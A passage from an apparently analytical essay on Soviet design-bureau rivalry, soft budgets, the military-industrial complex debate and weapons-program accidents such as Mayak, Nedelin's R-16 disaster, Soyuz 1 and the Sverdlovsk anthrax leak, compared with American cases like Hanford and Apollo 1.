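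Glushko kept trying to replace the N1 or its engines. He first offered his engines for Yangel's rival rocket, then asked for a new study of the N1 with his engines in it, and finally joined Chelomei in proposing another moon rocket, the UR-700. Keldysh's reviewers recommended only more preliminary research on the UR-700, but RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet spaceflight, reports that a decree of November 1967 gave the project another year. More than 500 organizations were then working on the N1. The government dropped the UR-700 in 1968.

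### Four launches

Korolev died during surgery in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over. The N1 had 30 engines in its first stage and an automatic system that could shut down any faulty engine. All four flights failed before the first stage had finished firing.

| Launch | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| February 1969 | Engines returned to full power too quickly after a planned reduction. An oxygen line broke, a fire started, and the control system shut down all 30 engines. |
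| July 3, 1969 | A stray piece of metal entered an oxygen pump, which exploded. The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, less than three weeks before the American landing. |
| June 1971 | Unexpected aerodynamic forces made the rocket roll, and it broke apart between the second and third stages. |
| November 23, 1972 | The rocket exploded after 107 seconds, seven seconds before the second stage was due to take over. |

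The organizations even disputed the cause of the last failure. The official commission blamed one of Kuznetsov's engines. Kuznetsov, whose minister had hinted before the launch that he would close Kuznetsov's bureau, insisted that a pressure surge had broken a pipe in the rocket. Invention & Technology gives roughly Kuznetsov's explanation, though the commission found that the flight data did not support it.

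By early 1974 another N1 with improved engines was almost ready, and engineers planned to launch it in August. But in May the Politburo dismissed Mishin, merged his bureau with Glushko's, and put Glushko in charge. He suspended the N1 within weeks and had the remaining rockets cut up for scrap. He then proposed a family of giant rockets that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene.

Siddiqi puts the cost of the landing program at 4.5 billion rubles. At the official exchange rate of the 1960s, this was about $5 billion, a fifth of the $25 billion that Mishin said the Americans had spent. Mishin thought the difference was almost tenfold. Soviet officials set both prices and exchange rates, so neither ratio is exact.

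### Did rivalry sink the N1?

Many participants blamed the failure on the break between Korolev and Glushko, and Siddiqi largely agrees. Losing Glushko, the country's best engine designer, hurt the program. Kuznetsov also struggled to get time at the main engine test site, where most of the facilities served Glushko's missile engines.

But Glushko's engines might not have saved the N1. When his own bureau studied fitting them to the rocket in 1973, it found that they would considerably reduce its lifting capacity, as Korolev had argued in 1962. Kuznetsov's engines also had some potential. In 2013 two improved versions, which never flew on the N1, powered the American Antares rocket on a successful flight, although another failed the following year and destroyed an Antares.

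The lack of ground tests is a more direct explanation. Korolev had no money for a stand large enough to fire the whole first stage, so its 30 engines first ran together in flight. His longtime deputy Leonid Voskresensky resigned in 1964 after a furious argument about this. A full test could well have exposed the oxygen line that broke on the first flight, and perhaps shown that the pumps needed filters, which the engineers added after the second flight. It would probably not have revealed the roll that destroyed the third rocket. NASA fired complete stages of its Saturn V moon rocket on the ground, and all 13 Saturn Vs reached orbit. A Soviet specialist quoted in Invention & Technology estimated that the Americans spent $15 billion on test facilities and the Soviet Union about $1 billion.

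Money was short mainly because the armed forces were paying for a huge expansion of the missile force, and two successive defense ministers opposed flights to the moon. According to Erickson, the Soviet Union spent roughly twice the share of its national output on space that the United States did, but far less money in total. Rivalry made the shortage worse by dividing the money among the N1, Chelomei's flights around the moon and the UR-700.

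The late start alone would probably have lost the Soviet Union the race. The N1 first flew five months before Americans walked on the moon, and no new rocket was likely to go from its first test to a landing in that time. Rivalry better explains why the Soviet Union never landed anyone, since it weakened the program for years and put Glushko, the N1's main opponent, in charge of the rocket. Even then, he needed the support of political leaders to end the program, and they had little reason to pay for a landing after the Americans had already made one.

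### Two missiles for the same job

Rivalry did not prevent success when the armed forces wanted the product. In the early 1960s Khrushchev approved two intercontinental missiles with similar capabilities, Chelomei's UR-200 and Yangel's R-36, although RussianSpaceWeb notes that only one was expected to enter service. After Khrushchev, Chelomei's protector, fell from power in 1964, the new leadership canceled the UR-200.

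The next contest had a less clear result. In the late 1960s Yangel and Chelomei fought over the third generation of Soviet intercontinental missiles, a dispute so bitter that people called it the "little civil war". A Russian account on epizodyspace.ru (2021) describes Chelomei's initial idea as an "armada" of 5,000 missiles. Yangel wanted more powerful missiles, each with several separately aimed warheads, in silos strong enough to survive a nuclear attack. Defense minister Andrei Grechko supported Chelomei, and Ustinov supported Yangel.

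Chelomei then offered his own multiple-warhead missile, and Brezhnev avoided choosing between it and Yangel's. In August 1970 the government approved Chelomei's UR-100N, and in September the ministry responsible for missiles approved Yangel's MR UR-100. The NASA history describes their capabilities as almost identical and estimates that the duplication wasted billions of rubles. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's senior engineers, later admitted that the country kept producing several parallel lines of missiles with "unjustified redundancy".

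It is less clear that building both Chelomei's and Yangel's missiles made the Soviet arsenal larger. A Soviet-American agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, so the new missiles mostly replaced older ones. At their peak, the Soviet Union had about 360 of Chelomei's missiles, with six warheads each, and 150 of Yangel's, with four each, for a total of about 2,760 warheads in 510 silos. Yangel's missile alone would have put 2,040 warheads in the same silos, and Chelomei's alone 3,060. The large increase in warheads came from putting several on each missile, which both designers proposed and the United States had already begun to do. Two production lines may have filled the silos sooner, but the surest effect of building both missiles was a higher cost.

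### The computer network that ministries blocked

Competition between state organizations could also stop a technology. Benjamin Peters, a historian of media, describes one case in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kiev, proposed a national computer network, later called OGAS, from the Russian for "All-State Automated System". It would have connected factories and planning offices so that planners could manage the economy with up-to-date information.

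OGAS threatened the officials who ran the command economy, even though it seemed ideal for such a system. A ministry that controlled the network would know what the others were doing, and the others would lose control of their own figures. When the Politburo considered the plan in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. Peters attributes this largely to fear that the network would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration at his ministry's expense. The Politburo approved more computers for individual enterprises but not the network that would have joined them. Ministries kept building separate systems, many of which could not work together.

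The decision came within weeks of Brezhnev's approval of both missiles. Brezhnev could satisfy Yangel and Chelomei by funding both, because neither missile needed the other bureau's cooperation. A national network needed every ministry's cooperation, so a single powerful opponent could badly damage it. The armed forces also wanted missiles, whereas OGAS was mainly a tool for civilian planning. Peters contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which researchers built cooperatively with government money. In his view, the Americans cooperated as socialists were expected to, while the Soviet ministries competed like capitalists.

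### Competition without bankruptcy

In a market, a firm that keeps losing contracts eventually runs out of money. Glushko lost the most important engine contract in the Soviet space program, but his bureau kept growing because the armed forces kept buying its missile engines. Twelve years later he took over Korolev's old bureau, which had rejected his engines. Soviet bureaus could also continue a rejected project at the state's expense by finding another patron. The government did sometimes close projects, such as Chelomei's UR-200, but it closed that one after a change of leader, so the decision may not have reflected the missile's merits.

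NASA was the only American customer for a moon rocket, and private companies competed for its contracts, so the American program was not a free market either. Erickson credits this arrangement, with NASA as a firm referee, for much of Apollo's success. Smithsonian magazine even describes NASA as the centralized system and the Soviet program as something like a "socialist version of a competitive market". The United States also duplicated work in the 1950s, when the Air Force paid for two intercontinental missiles, Convair's Atlas and Martin's Titan. The important difference in the moon race seems to have been that NASA could choose one design and enforce that choice. Private ownership may have made this easier, since a losing company could turn to other business, but a Soviet leader with enough time and interest could presumably have enforced a choice too.

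Siddiqi uses the N1 to criticize an older view, which he associates with the historian Loren Graham, that Soviet science was uniformly large, orthodox and centralized. In his view, historians generalized too readily from the atomic bomb, which was the exception. Disorder and competition were normal in other large projects, including missile defense and particle-beam weapons. He adds that officials usually funded competing designs more to reduce the risk of failure than to encourage new ideas.

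Barry (1996), in *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy*, concludes instead that the chief designers' influence on space policy was systematically restricted after 1960, and that a handful of Party leaders controlled the program for political purposes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Party leaders decided whether to go to the moon and how much to spend, while the designers fought over who would do it and with which rocket. But Glushko's refusal in 1962 and the two missiles of 1970 are hard to explain if the leaders also had firm control over the choice of designer and rocket.

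American pressure also mattered in these fights, though often because designers cited it in their arguments. Korolev and Glushko used it to argue for different propellants, and officials could not easily tell real American projects from journalists' speculation. The United States gave Soviet designers a justification their leaders would accept, but the designers were also competing for contracts and influence, which they would have wanted whichever country was the enemy.

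## Soviet defense-industry interests and soft budgets compared with the profit motive

Korolev, Glushko and Chelomei fought for contracts even though none of them could keep the money. If officials throughout the Soviet defense industry had similar reasons to want more work, they may have driven up military spending much as critics say profit-seeking companies do in the United States. Economists have studied this question in the Soviet archives and in Hungary, where a communist government tried to make state firms care about profit.

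### Why state firms wanted to grow

János Kornai (1979), in *The Dilemmas of a Socialist Economy*, explained why Hungarian state firms could keep losing money without having to close. A reform in January 1968 had freed them from compulsory production targets and let their workers share in profits. When a firm lost money, its managers could cut costs or find better products, or they could complain to the authorities and ask for help. The authorities usually gave it, through a subsidy, a tax exemption, a cheap loan or permission to raise prices. In the first ten years of the reform, almost no Hungarian firm went bankrupt, even after world prices jumped in the 1970s.

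Kornai said firms have a soft budget constraint when managers expect the state to cover their losses. The more confidently they expect this, the softer the constraint is. In Hungary, the state also took almost two-thirds of firms' gross profits and redistributed them, so managers had little to gain from profit as well as little to lose from failure.

Managers wanted to expand all the same. Kornai's *Economics of Shortage* (1980) calls this "investment hunger". The head of a bigger enterprise has higher rank and more influence, and most managers believe that their factory's work is important. Private owners also like growth, but they worry about building a plant whose output nobody will buy. Managers whose losses the state will cover don't have this worry, so they keep asking for investment until someone higher up refuses.

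Kornai was writing mostly about civilian firms in a reformed economy, so applying his argument to Soviet missile factories takes some inference. The inference seems reasonable, because Soviet defense plants had soft budgets and planners gave them priority when rationing materials. In Richardson's equations, this would lower the fatigue coefficient, since the organizations asking for more weapons felt little of the cost.

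Directors in civilian industries, such as shoe manufacturing, had investment hunger too. It can explain why the defense industry always wanted more, but not why the state gave it so much more than it gave shoe factories. Only a military threat or unusual political influence could explain that difference.

### The debate over a Soviet military-industrial complex

In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned Americans about the influence of a "military-industrial complex", the combination of a huge military establishment and a large arms industry. Many writers have since applied the phrase to the Soviet Union. Harrison (2001), in *Soviet Industry and the Red Army Under Stalin*, argues that the phrase should apply only if the army and the arms industry worked together to get more money than the country's defense required, and that heavy military spending alone is not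 enough.

Competing organizations would have had good reason to cooperate secretly. Suppose four organizations compete for a project that offers a surplus of 100. If each has a one-in-four chance of winning, each is willing to spend up to 25 on lobbying, and together they can use up the whole surplus. If they secretly cooperate, they can keep some of it.

Scholars have disagreed about how far the Soviet Union fit the idea of a military-industrial complex. Mikhail Agursky and Hannes Adomeit saw some truth in the saying that the United States has a military-industrial complex while the Soviet Union is one, because no independent civilian groups there could resist military demands. But they thought it went too far to describe the whole country this way. Vernon Aspaturian distinguished a loose version, in which soldiers, industrialists and politicians share interests, from a tight one, in which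 they act as a single political force. He placed the Soviet Union between the two.

Harrison found that the army and heavy industry each pressed for more resources in the Stalin period, but found no evidence that they did so together. After the Second World War, the minister for the chemical industry fought for more resources for uranium, but the Special Committee that ran the bomb project had no members from the armed forces. Beria opposed giving the finished bombs to the army.

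Harrison explains the lack of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. The army and industry can each promise to support a high plan, under which industry produces more weapons and the army buys more. If both keep the promise, Stalin finds it harder to take resources from one for the other, and takes them from consumers and farmers instead. But either side can cheat by supporting a low plan. The table gives industry's payoff first and the army's second.

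| | Army supports a high plan | Army supports a low plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry supports a high plan | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Industry supports a low plan | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If only industry cheats, the army has a large budget but few weapons to spend it on, so factories can raise prices and lower quality. If only the army cheats, factories have more capacity than orders, and the army can demand better weapons for less. By cheating, industry gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 when the army keeps its promise, and 0 instead of −1 when the army cheats. The army faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and neither gains anything.

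Distrust between Soviet soldiers and industrialists made it harder for them to coordinate in pushing for more military spending. This held spending down, even as distrust between the Soviet Union and the United States pushed it up.

People who expect to deal with each other again can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that anyone who cheats is never trusted again, and let p be the chance, after each round, that the same officials will meet for another. Keeping the promise is worth 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p), and cheating is worth 2 once and nothing afterward. Keeping the promise is therefore worth at least as much as cheating only if p is at least one half. Harrison's payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold matters little, but frequent changes of personnel clearly make cooperation harder. Stalin moved officials around partly for this reason, and wanted them loyal to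 him rather than to one another.

After Stalin died, senior officials kept their posts much longer. Dmitri Ustinov, who had sold weapons to the army as Stalin's minister of armaments, became minister of defense in 1976 and took charge of buying them. Harrison therefore thinks the idea of a military-industrial complex may fit the later Soviet Union better, as the Russian historian Irina Bystrova had argued. The evidence for this is thinner. In *The structure and development of the Soviet defence-industry complex*, Barber, Harrison and colleagues (2000) could not rule out such a complex in the last three decades of the Soviet state, which their research did not cover.

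Secrecy gave the industry some power even under Stalin. In the 1930s factory managers tried to keep military representatives from seeing production costs, arguing that the representatives did not need to know them. According to Barber and colleagues, secrecy also prevented planners from questioning producers' demands for resources.

### How factories took advantage of the army

The army and its suppliers bargained over individual contracts much as a private buyer and seller would. Harrison and Markevich, in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, use a contract for 100 guns to argue that industry had the stronger position because the army could not easily find another supplier.

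The army agrees to pay 100,000 rubles for 100 good guns, which cost 1,000 rubles each to make. The factory can also make an inferior gun that looks the same but costs 500 rubles to make and is worth only 250 to the army. Finding another supplier would cost the army 45,000 rubles. The factory therefore delivers 40 good guns and 60 inferior ones, which saves it 30,000 rubles. The army receives guns worth 55,000 rubles, so it loses 45,000, the same amount it would lose by switching suppliers. Since the army loses 15,000 more than the factory gains, both could do better if the factory delivered between 55 and 70 good guns and no inferior ones. But the factory would then visibly miss its target, and would need the army to keep quiet about it.

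The army could have avoided the problem by taking over the factories. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, then chief of staff, proposed in 1927 that the army control appointments, plans and investment in the defense industry. Stalin would not allow it, because he did not want soldiers and industrialists to combine against him. Long-term contracts could not solve the problem either, because the government rewrote all contracts every year.

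The army responded by putting its own inspectors in the factories, under a system set up by a 1930 reform. Inspectors could go anywhere in a plant at any hour, read its technical documents and refuse defective weapons. The army paid them well and forbade them to take anything from the factory. Inspectors and their assistants numbered two or three thousand in 1938 and more than 20,000 by 1940. They could be very strict. In early 1934 the gun factory at Tula submitted 3,000 carbines for inspection 23,000 times, nearly eight times each on average.

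But the army needed weapons, so inspectors could not reject everything. In 1942 one large factory was newly assembled from plants evacuated from the war zones, and only 7 percent of its tanks had no recorded defects when the army accepted them. Inspectors also helped factories hide late deliveries in return for better quality. In 1944 one inspector and a factory director signed a cable reporting that the factory had completed 101.5 percent of its April program, although both knew that the figure included part of May's.

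Harrison and Markevich say that Soviet weapons were good enough to win the war. The system also seems to have favored the army more in later decades. Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, describes a buyer's market in which the defense ministry could refuse inferior products. The two accounts differ partly because Alexander compares the army with Soviet civilian customers, who had to take what they could get, while Harrison and Markevich compare what the army received with what it had ordered.

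These records suggest that the factories' interests pushed the arms race forward less steadily than the profit motive might. A private arms maker that earns money on each missile wants to sell more. A Soviet factory director typically wanted more machinery and labor but a lower production target, because both made the plan easier to fulfill. Design bureaus, which depended on new projects, had much more reason to promote new weapons.

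### How much the Soviet Union spent

If powerful interests were inflating the Soviet military budget, it might show up in the share of national output spent on defense. The table gives estimates that Harrison collected.

| Period | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1928 | 2% | |
| 1937–38 | 6% (1937) | 1.2% (1938) |
| 1940 | 15% | |
| 1942–43 | More than 60% | |
| 1950 | 9% | |
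| 1960s–1980s | 10–13% (lower estimates), 13–16% (higher estimates) | 9% (1960), 8% (1970), less than 6% (1980) |

Some critics thought the postwar figures far too low, and several Soviet dissidents put the true share above 40 percent. These higher estimates may include civil defense, military training for civilians, strategic roads and the cost of keeping civilian factories ready to make weapons. Harrison doubts that most of this belongs in the total. A railroad built for the army also carries grain, and officials in every country learn to give military reasons for projects they want anyway, as the United States did when it called its new highways "defense" highways.

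The official numbers don't settle the matter. Barber and colleagues report that the published defense budget understated spending from 1959 until the end of the Soviet Union, and by a growing amount. According to Alexander, the government planned weapons in physical quantities and used the budget mainly to record the spending afterward. Quite possibly, no one in the Soviet government had a reliable total either.

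Even the accepted estimates look less extreme given the relative size of the two economies. After the war, the American economy was always at least twice as large as the Soviet one. So if the Soviet Union spent 16 percent of its output on defense in 1970, that was equivalent to at most 8 percent of American output, which is what the United States was spending. A poorer country that wants to match a richer one has to spend a larger share of its output. Relative size explains less of the difference by 1980, when the American share had fallen below 6 percent.

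Before the war the Soviet Union had an even better reason to spend heavily. Germany was already spending 15 percent of its national income on the military in 1937, and Soviet spending was probably only about half of Germany's in real terms. Harrison also mentions economist Michelle Garfinkel's theory that democracies spend less on defense because politicians who may soon lose office gain less from long-term security. A dictator who expects to stay in power has no such reason to hold back. The Soviet burden could therefore have been high even without an industrial lobby, and we cannot tell from the spending totals how much the lobby mattered.

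### Who started each round of the arms race

During the Cold War, Western analysts disagreed about why the Soviet Union built the forces it did. *Why the Soviets Buy the Weapons They Do*, published in 1984, reviews three books on the question. One attributed Soviet forces mainly to Western threats, and another to bureaucratic politics and a military-industrial complex. The third, by Holloway, combined both explanations.

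In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the reviewer, political scientist Matthew Evangelista, went on to compare how new weapons began in each country. He found that American innovations usually came "from the bottom". Researchers in companies and government laboratories, along with military officers, thought of a weapon and then built support for it. Soviet innovations came "from the top", when leaders ordered a response to a foreign development. The United States usually introduced new military technology first, and the Soviet Union usually reacted.

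This is probably the best evidence in the Soviet-American record for the claim that capitalism makes races worse. It also fits the history of the hydrogen bomb, where a Soviet recommendation went without action for months, until Truman announced the American program. If each new weapon needs someone to start it, and capitalist countries have many more people who can, then two states without private firms might go through fewer rounds of competition.

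The difference Evangelista describes, though, has more to do with researchers' freedom to promote new weapons than with profit. His paired case studies concern tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield. One of their early American advocates was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos and who had no company that stood to profit. In *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (1989), Evangelista attributes the initiative for the American missile defense program of the 1980s mainly to physicists and weapons designers associated with government laboratories. Like corporate researchers, these scientists were free to propose a weapon and look for allies in Congress or the armed forces. A country could allow or restrict this freedom whether its laboratories were publicly or privately owned.

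Soviet designers proposed weapons too, as the missile programs show, though they needed a patron near the top. The Soviet Union also moved first in some important cases, such as launching the first satellite, and the United States then hurried to catch up.

Capitalism may still have sped up the race indirectly. Kornai's *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010) argues that capitalist economies produced every revolutionary new civilian product, while socialist ones produced new military products at most. According to Evangelista, many Soviet observers saw a direct connection between America's civilian technology and its weapons. If they were right, even profit-seeking firms that never sold to the Pentagon made American weapons more advanced and gave Soviet leaders more to respond to. This partly supports the aggravation claim, though American wealth and scientific talent would have had some of the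 same effect under any system.

Evangelista's evidence is less relevant to how fast a government moves once it has decided to act. Stalin, for example, could expand the atomic project without persuading a legislature or investors.

### Profit and its Soviet counterpart

The closest Soviet counterpart to profit was the combination of rank, resources and security that came with running a large, favored organization.

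| | Private profit | Soviet counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it rewards | Earning more than the firm spends | Fulfilling the plan, winning resources and keeping the leaders' favor |
| Who keeps the gain | Owners, who can sell it or leave it to their children | Officials, mostly for as long as they hold their posts |
| What limits it | Losses, competition and bankruptcy | Shortages of labor and materials, rival claims and refusal from above |
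| Who can stop it | Owners, lenders, customers and the government | The top political leaders |

Soviet and capitalist producers differ less in their budget limits when they make arms than most firms do. Harrison and Markevich note that governments everywhere consider the largest defense contractors too important to fail. By the end of the 1980s, the Pentagon was paying for a substantial share of its private contractors' investment and research. Such a company has a fairly soft budget but can still pay its profits to shareholders.

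Bankruptcy can stop a private contractor without stopping an arms race, because the government still wants the missile and a competitor can take over the orders. But owners and lenders can close a failing project without asking the officials who approved it. State firms lack this check. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that officials who supervise a failing state firm prefer to keep it running and hope it recovers, because closing it would mean admitting their own failure. A Soviet minister responsible for a bad missile would have had much the same reason to keep funding it.

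Stopping a Soviet weapons program therefore depended on very few people, who could act quickly when they changed their minds. Gorbachev announced cuts in December 1988, and by Alexander's account they began to affect major orders and production lines immediately.

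## Accidents and secret weapons: did racing without profit cut fewer corners?

Soviet leaders could cancel a missile, and they could also have stopped a dangerous launch or closed a leaking plant. In theory, they had better reasons to do so than private owners. A company that pours waste into a river saves money, while the people downstream bear the harm. Economists call this harm an externality, and the company can ignore it unless a court or regulator steps in. The Soviet state owned the plant, the farms downstream and the hospitals that treated the sick, so it would eventually pay for much of the damage. Lovely similarly expects that governments would spend more than firms on reducing risks to society. If this is right, Soviet weapons programs should have cut fewer corners than profit-seeking companies would.

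### Waste in the Techa River

Mayak, the plutonium complex near Chelyabinsk, started its first reactor in June 1948. After the first Soviet bomb, Moscow demanded more bombs in less time. According to the Environment & Society Portal, 17,245 workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958.

The plant soon ran short of tanks for its most radioactive waste, so managers released it into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) dates about 98 percent of the releases to the two years after December 1949. About 28,000 people lived along the river, and *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that nobody warned them. In the nearest village, the average dose was 140 rem, roughly what a person receives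 from natural sources in 500 years. A later study of the riverside population found 37 cases of leukemia, compared with an expected 14 to 23.

A 1951 survey revealed the contamination, and managers diverted the waste to a lake with no outlet. The state moved 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961, but Standring and colleagues note that these residents had already received most of their dose.

The historian Kate Brown, who has compared Mayak with the American plutonium plant at Hanford, thinks rivalry encouraged the dumping. In Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013), she says that Soviet managers had a good idea of what went on at Hanford and felt that if the Americans were cutting corners on waste, they had to as well. But rivalry doesn't explain why nobody told the villagers to stop drinking the water. A warning would hardly have reduced plutonium output, though it might have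 drawn attention to a secret plant.

Mayak also kept waste in underground tanks that needed cooling. Some monitoring instruments had failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. The plant could not clean enough contaminated cooling water, so operators cooled the tanks only part of the time. On September 29, 1957, an unmonitored tank overheated and exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. Most of the radioactive material fell nearby, but the rest spread over an area where 270,000 people lived.

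The plant had no emergency plan. Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that its leaders were out of town, at the Moscow circus. Officials left prisoners in nearby barracks and had farmers, including children, bury the contaminated harvest with their bare hands. They eventually evacuated about 10,200 people. Several dozen people went to the hospital with radiation poisoning, but later deaths are much harder to count. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) report in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* that the United States stopped funding joint health studies of the region after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that many results remain unpublished.

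### A missile test for the anniversary

Mikhail Yangel's R-16 missile was the Soviet answer to the American Atlas. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, chaired the commission in charge of its first test. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), citing Boris Chertok's memoirs, reports that work was ahead of schedule for a July 1961 launch when Nedelin demanded one by November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

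RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes what followed. Crews fueled the missile on October 23, and about 150 people stayed on the pad against the safety rules. The officers responsible for the rules could not enforce them on Nedelin, their superior. Fuel was leaking, and then a faulty control panel opened the wrong fuel lines, which left the crew two days to launch. They had no procedure for draining the tanks. When someone proposed draining them anyway, Nedelin reportedly shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things.

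The next day he took calls from the Kremlin about when the missile would fly, then sat down within 20 meters of it. About 250 people were around the rocket that evening. Someone reset a switch that technicians had left in the wrong position, and the second-stage engine fired into the full tank below.

The official list had 74 dead, and later hospital deaths and two more bodies brought the total to 92. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives a range of 60 to 150. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not publish the true story until 1989. Investigators blamed a design fault and overconfident managers. Brezhnev, who led the investigation, said the guilty had already been punished.

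The R-16 first flew in February 1961, still five months before the target Chertok remembered. If he was right, the rush of October 1960 was due more to a Soviet holiday and Nedelin's ambition than to any date the Americans had set.

### Soyuz 1

American achievements played a larger part in the death of the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov. By early 1967 the Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. The Soviets had attempted three test launches of the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew. One craft was lost on reentry, another launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad, and the third craft came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

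Even so, most of the engineers and designers recommended a crewed flight, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. May Day was approaching, and Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that the mission would coincide with a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders. In March, the general in charge of cosmonaut training told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed three American astronauts in January and that the Soviet Union was not in a hurry.

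Komarov took off on April 23. The next day, his main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. The official commission found that air pressure had squeezed the container, but some engineers blamed factory workers who had baked the capsule's heat coating without the parachute containers in place, which left the containers' inner walls rough and sticky. Either fault would probably have killed the three cosmonauts due to launch in a second Soyuz the day after him.

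At least three senior people had objected to the launch but were outvoted. None had worried about the parachute, so listening to them might have saved Komarov only by delaying the flight for another test. Vasily Mishin, who headed the bureau, complained in 1990 of constant pressure from above but denied that it caused any errors. His denial is hard to accept, because his bureau put a man in a spacecraft that had never completed a successful flight.

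### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. At least 66 died, or 68 by some counts. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory known as Compound 19, and the National Security Archive describes intelligence that seemed to support them, including signs of roadblocks and a visit by Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov. Outside experts could not check either account properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anthrax Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1988) dismissed the American account as contradicted by the evidence.

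After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city. They interviewed doctors and victims' relatives, visited cemeteries and examined autopsy specimens that local pathologists had preserved. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to cause deaths in that pattern.

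The immediate cause seems to have been negligence. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. There is no sign of a rushed deadline or a particular American threat that week. Secrecy then kept doctors and families from learning what had happened.

### A weapons program after the rival had stopped

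President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own program. The National Security Archive calls the Soviet effort "unparalleled in scope and potential lethality".

The defense ministry ran its own laboratories, including Compound 19. In the early 1970s the government added Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and a leading advocate of the program, persuaded Brezhnev and the military that the new biology would have military uses. Stalin's support for the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko had badly damaged Soviet genetics, and weapons money helped rebuild the field. Ovchinnikov therefore had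 much the same reason to promise weapons as Korolev had to promise military uses for his moon rocket.

Many people in the program believed that the United States was cheating too. Alibek wrote that he had believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief, since it had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about American programs. The treaty had no inspection system, so Soviet officials could not easily learn the truth and had little fear of exposure.

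Richardson's equations help separate these motives. If country B has no weapons, A's equation becomes 0 = −ax + g, and A's arms level settles at g/a. A state whose rival has disarmed should build only what its own grievance supports. The Soviet program nevertheless grew, so its leaders were reacting to weapons that did not exist, responding to interests at home, or probably both.

This is a serious problem for the claim that Moscow was only keeping up with American profit seekers, because no American company was then making germ weapons. But the United States was still a nuclear rival, and its nuclear weapons made biological ones easier to give up. Nixon also had no large private industry to overcome, which gives some support to the claim that the profit motive aggravates arms races.

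The cover-up continued almost to the end of the Soviet Union. Documents that Hoffman (2010) published through the National Security Archive show the top leadership debating how to hide the program from American and British officials.

### The American record

The United States also took risks with other people's lives. Hanford's smokestacks released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania power plant, released at most 24 curies. Some of Hanford's iodine came from the Green Run, a deliberate experiment in December 1949. In Time and Place's *Plutonium Production* explains that the plant cooled the fuel for 16 days before processing it, instead of the usual 90 to 100. The Soviet Union used the shorter cooling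 time to get more plutonium.

On March 1, 1954, the hydrogen bomb in the American Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout reached inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Apollo 1 caught fire during a launch pad rehearsal on January 27, 1967, killing Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee.

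| Case | Who owned or built it | Deaths | When the public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mayak, 1949–57 | Soviet state | Unknown | 1976 abroad, 1989 officially |
| R-16, 1960 | Soviet state | 92 officially; estimates of 60–150 | 1989 in the Soviet press |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Soviet state | 1 | Death at once, details decades later |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet state | At least 66–68 | Foreign reports within months, cause confirmed in the 1990s |
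| Hanford, from 1944 | US government, with company operators | Unknown | Mostly in the 1980s |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | US government | 1 soon afterward; later deaths uncertain | Within weeks |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Private company, for NASA | 3 | At once; findings within about ten weeks |

These cases are a poor test of the profit motive, because the American government owned Hanford and ran Castle Bravo. DuPont, Hanford's first operator, made no real profit there. Apollo 1 was the only case in which a company, North American Aviation, had an ordinary profit at stake, and NASA set the company's deadlines and approved the spacecraft's design. The other comparisons are mostly between two publicly owned weapons programs under different political systems.

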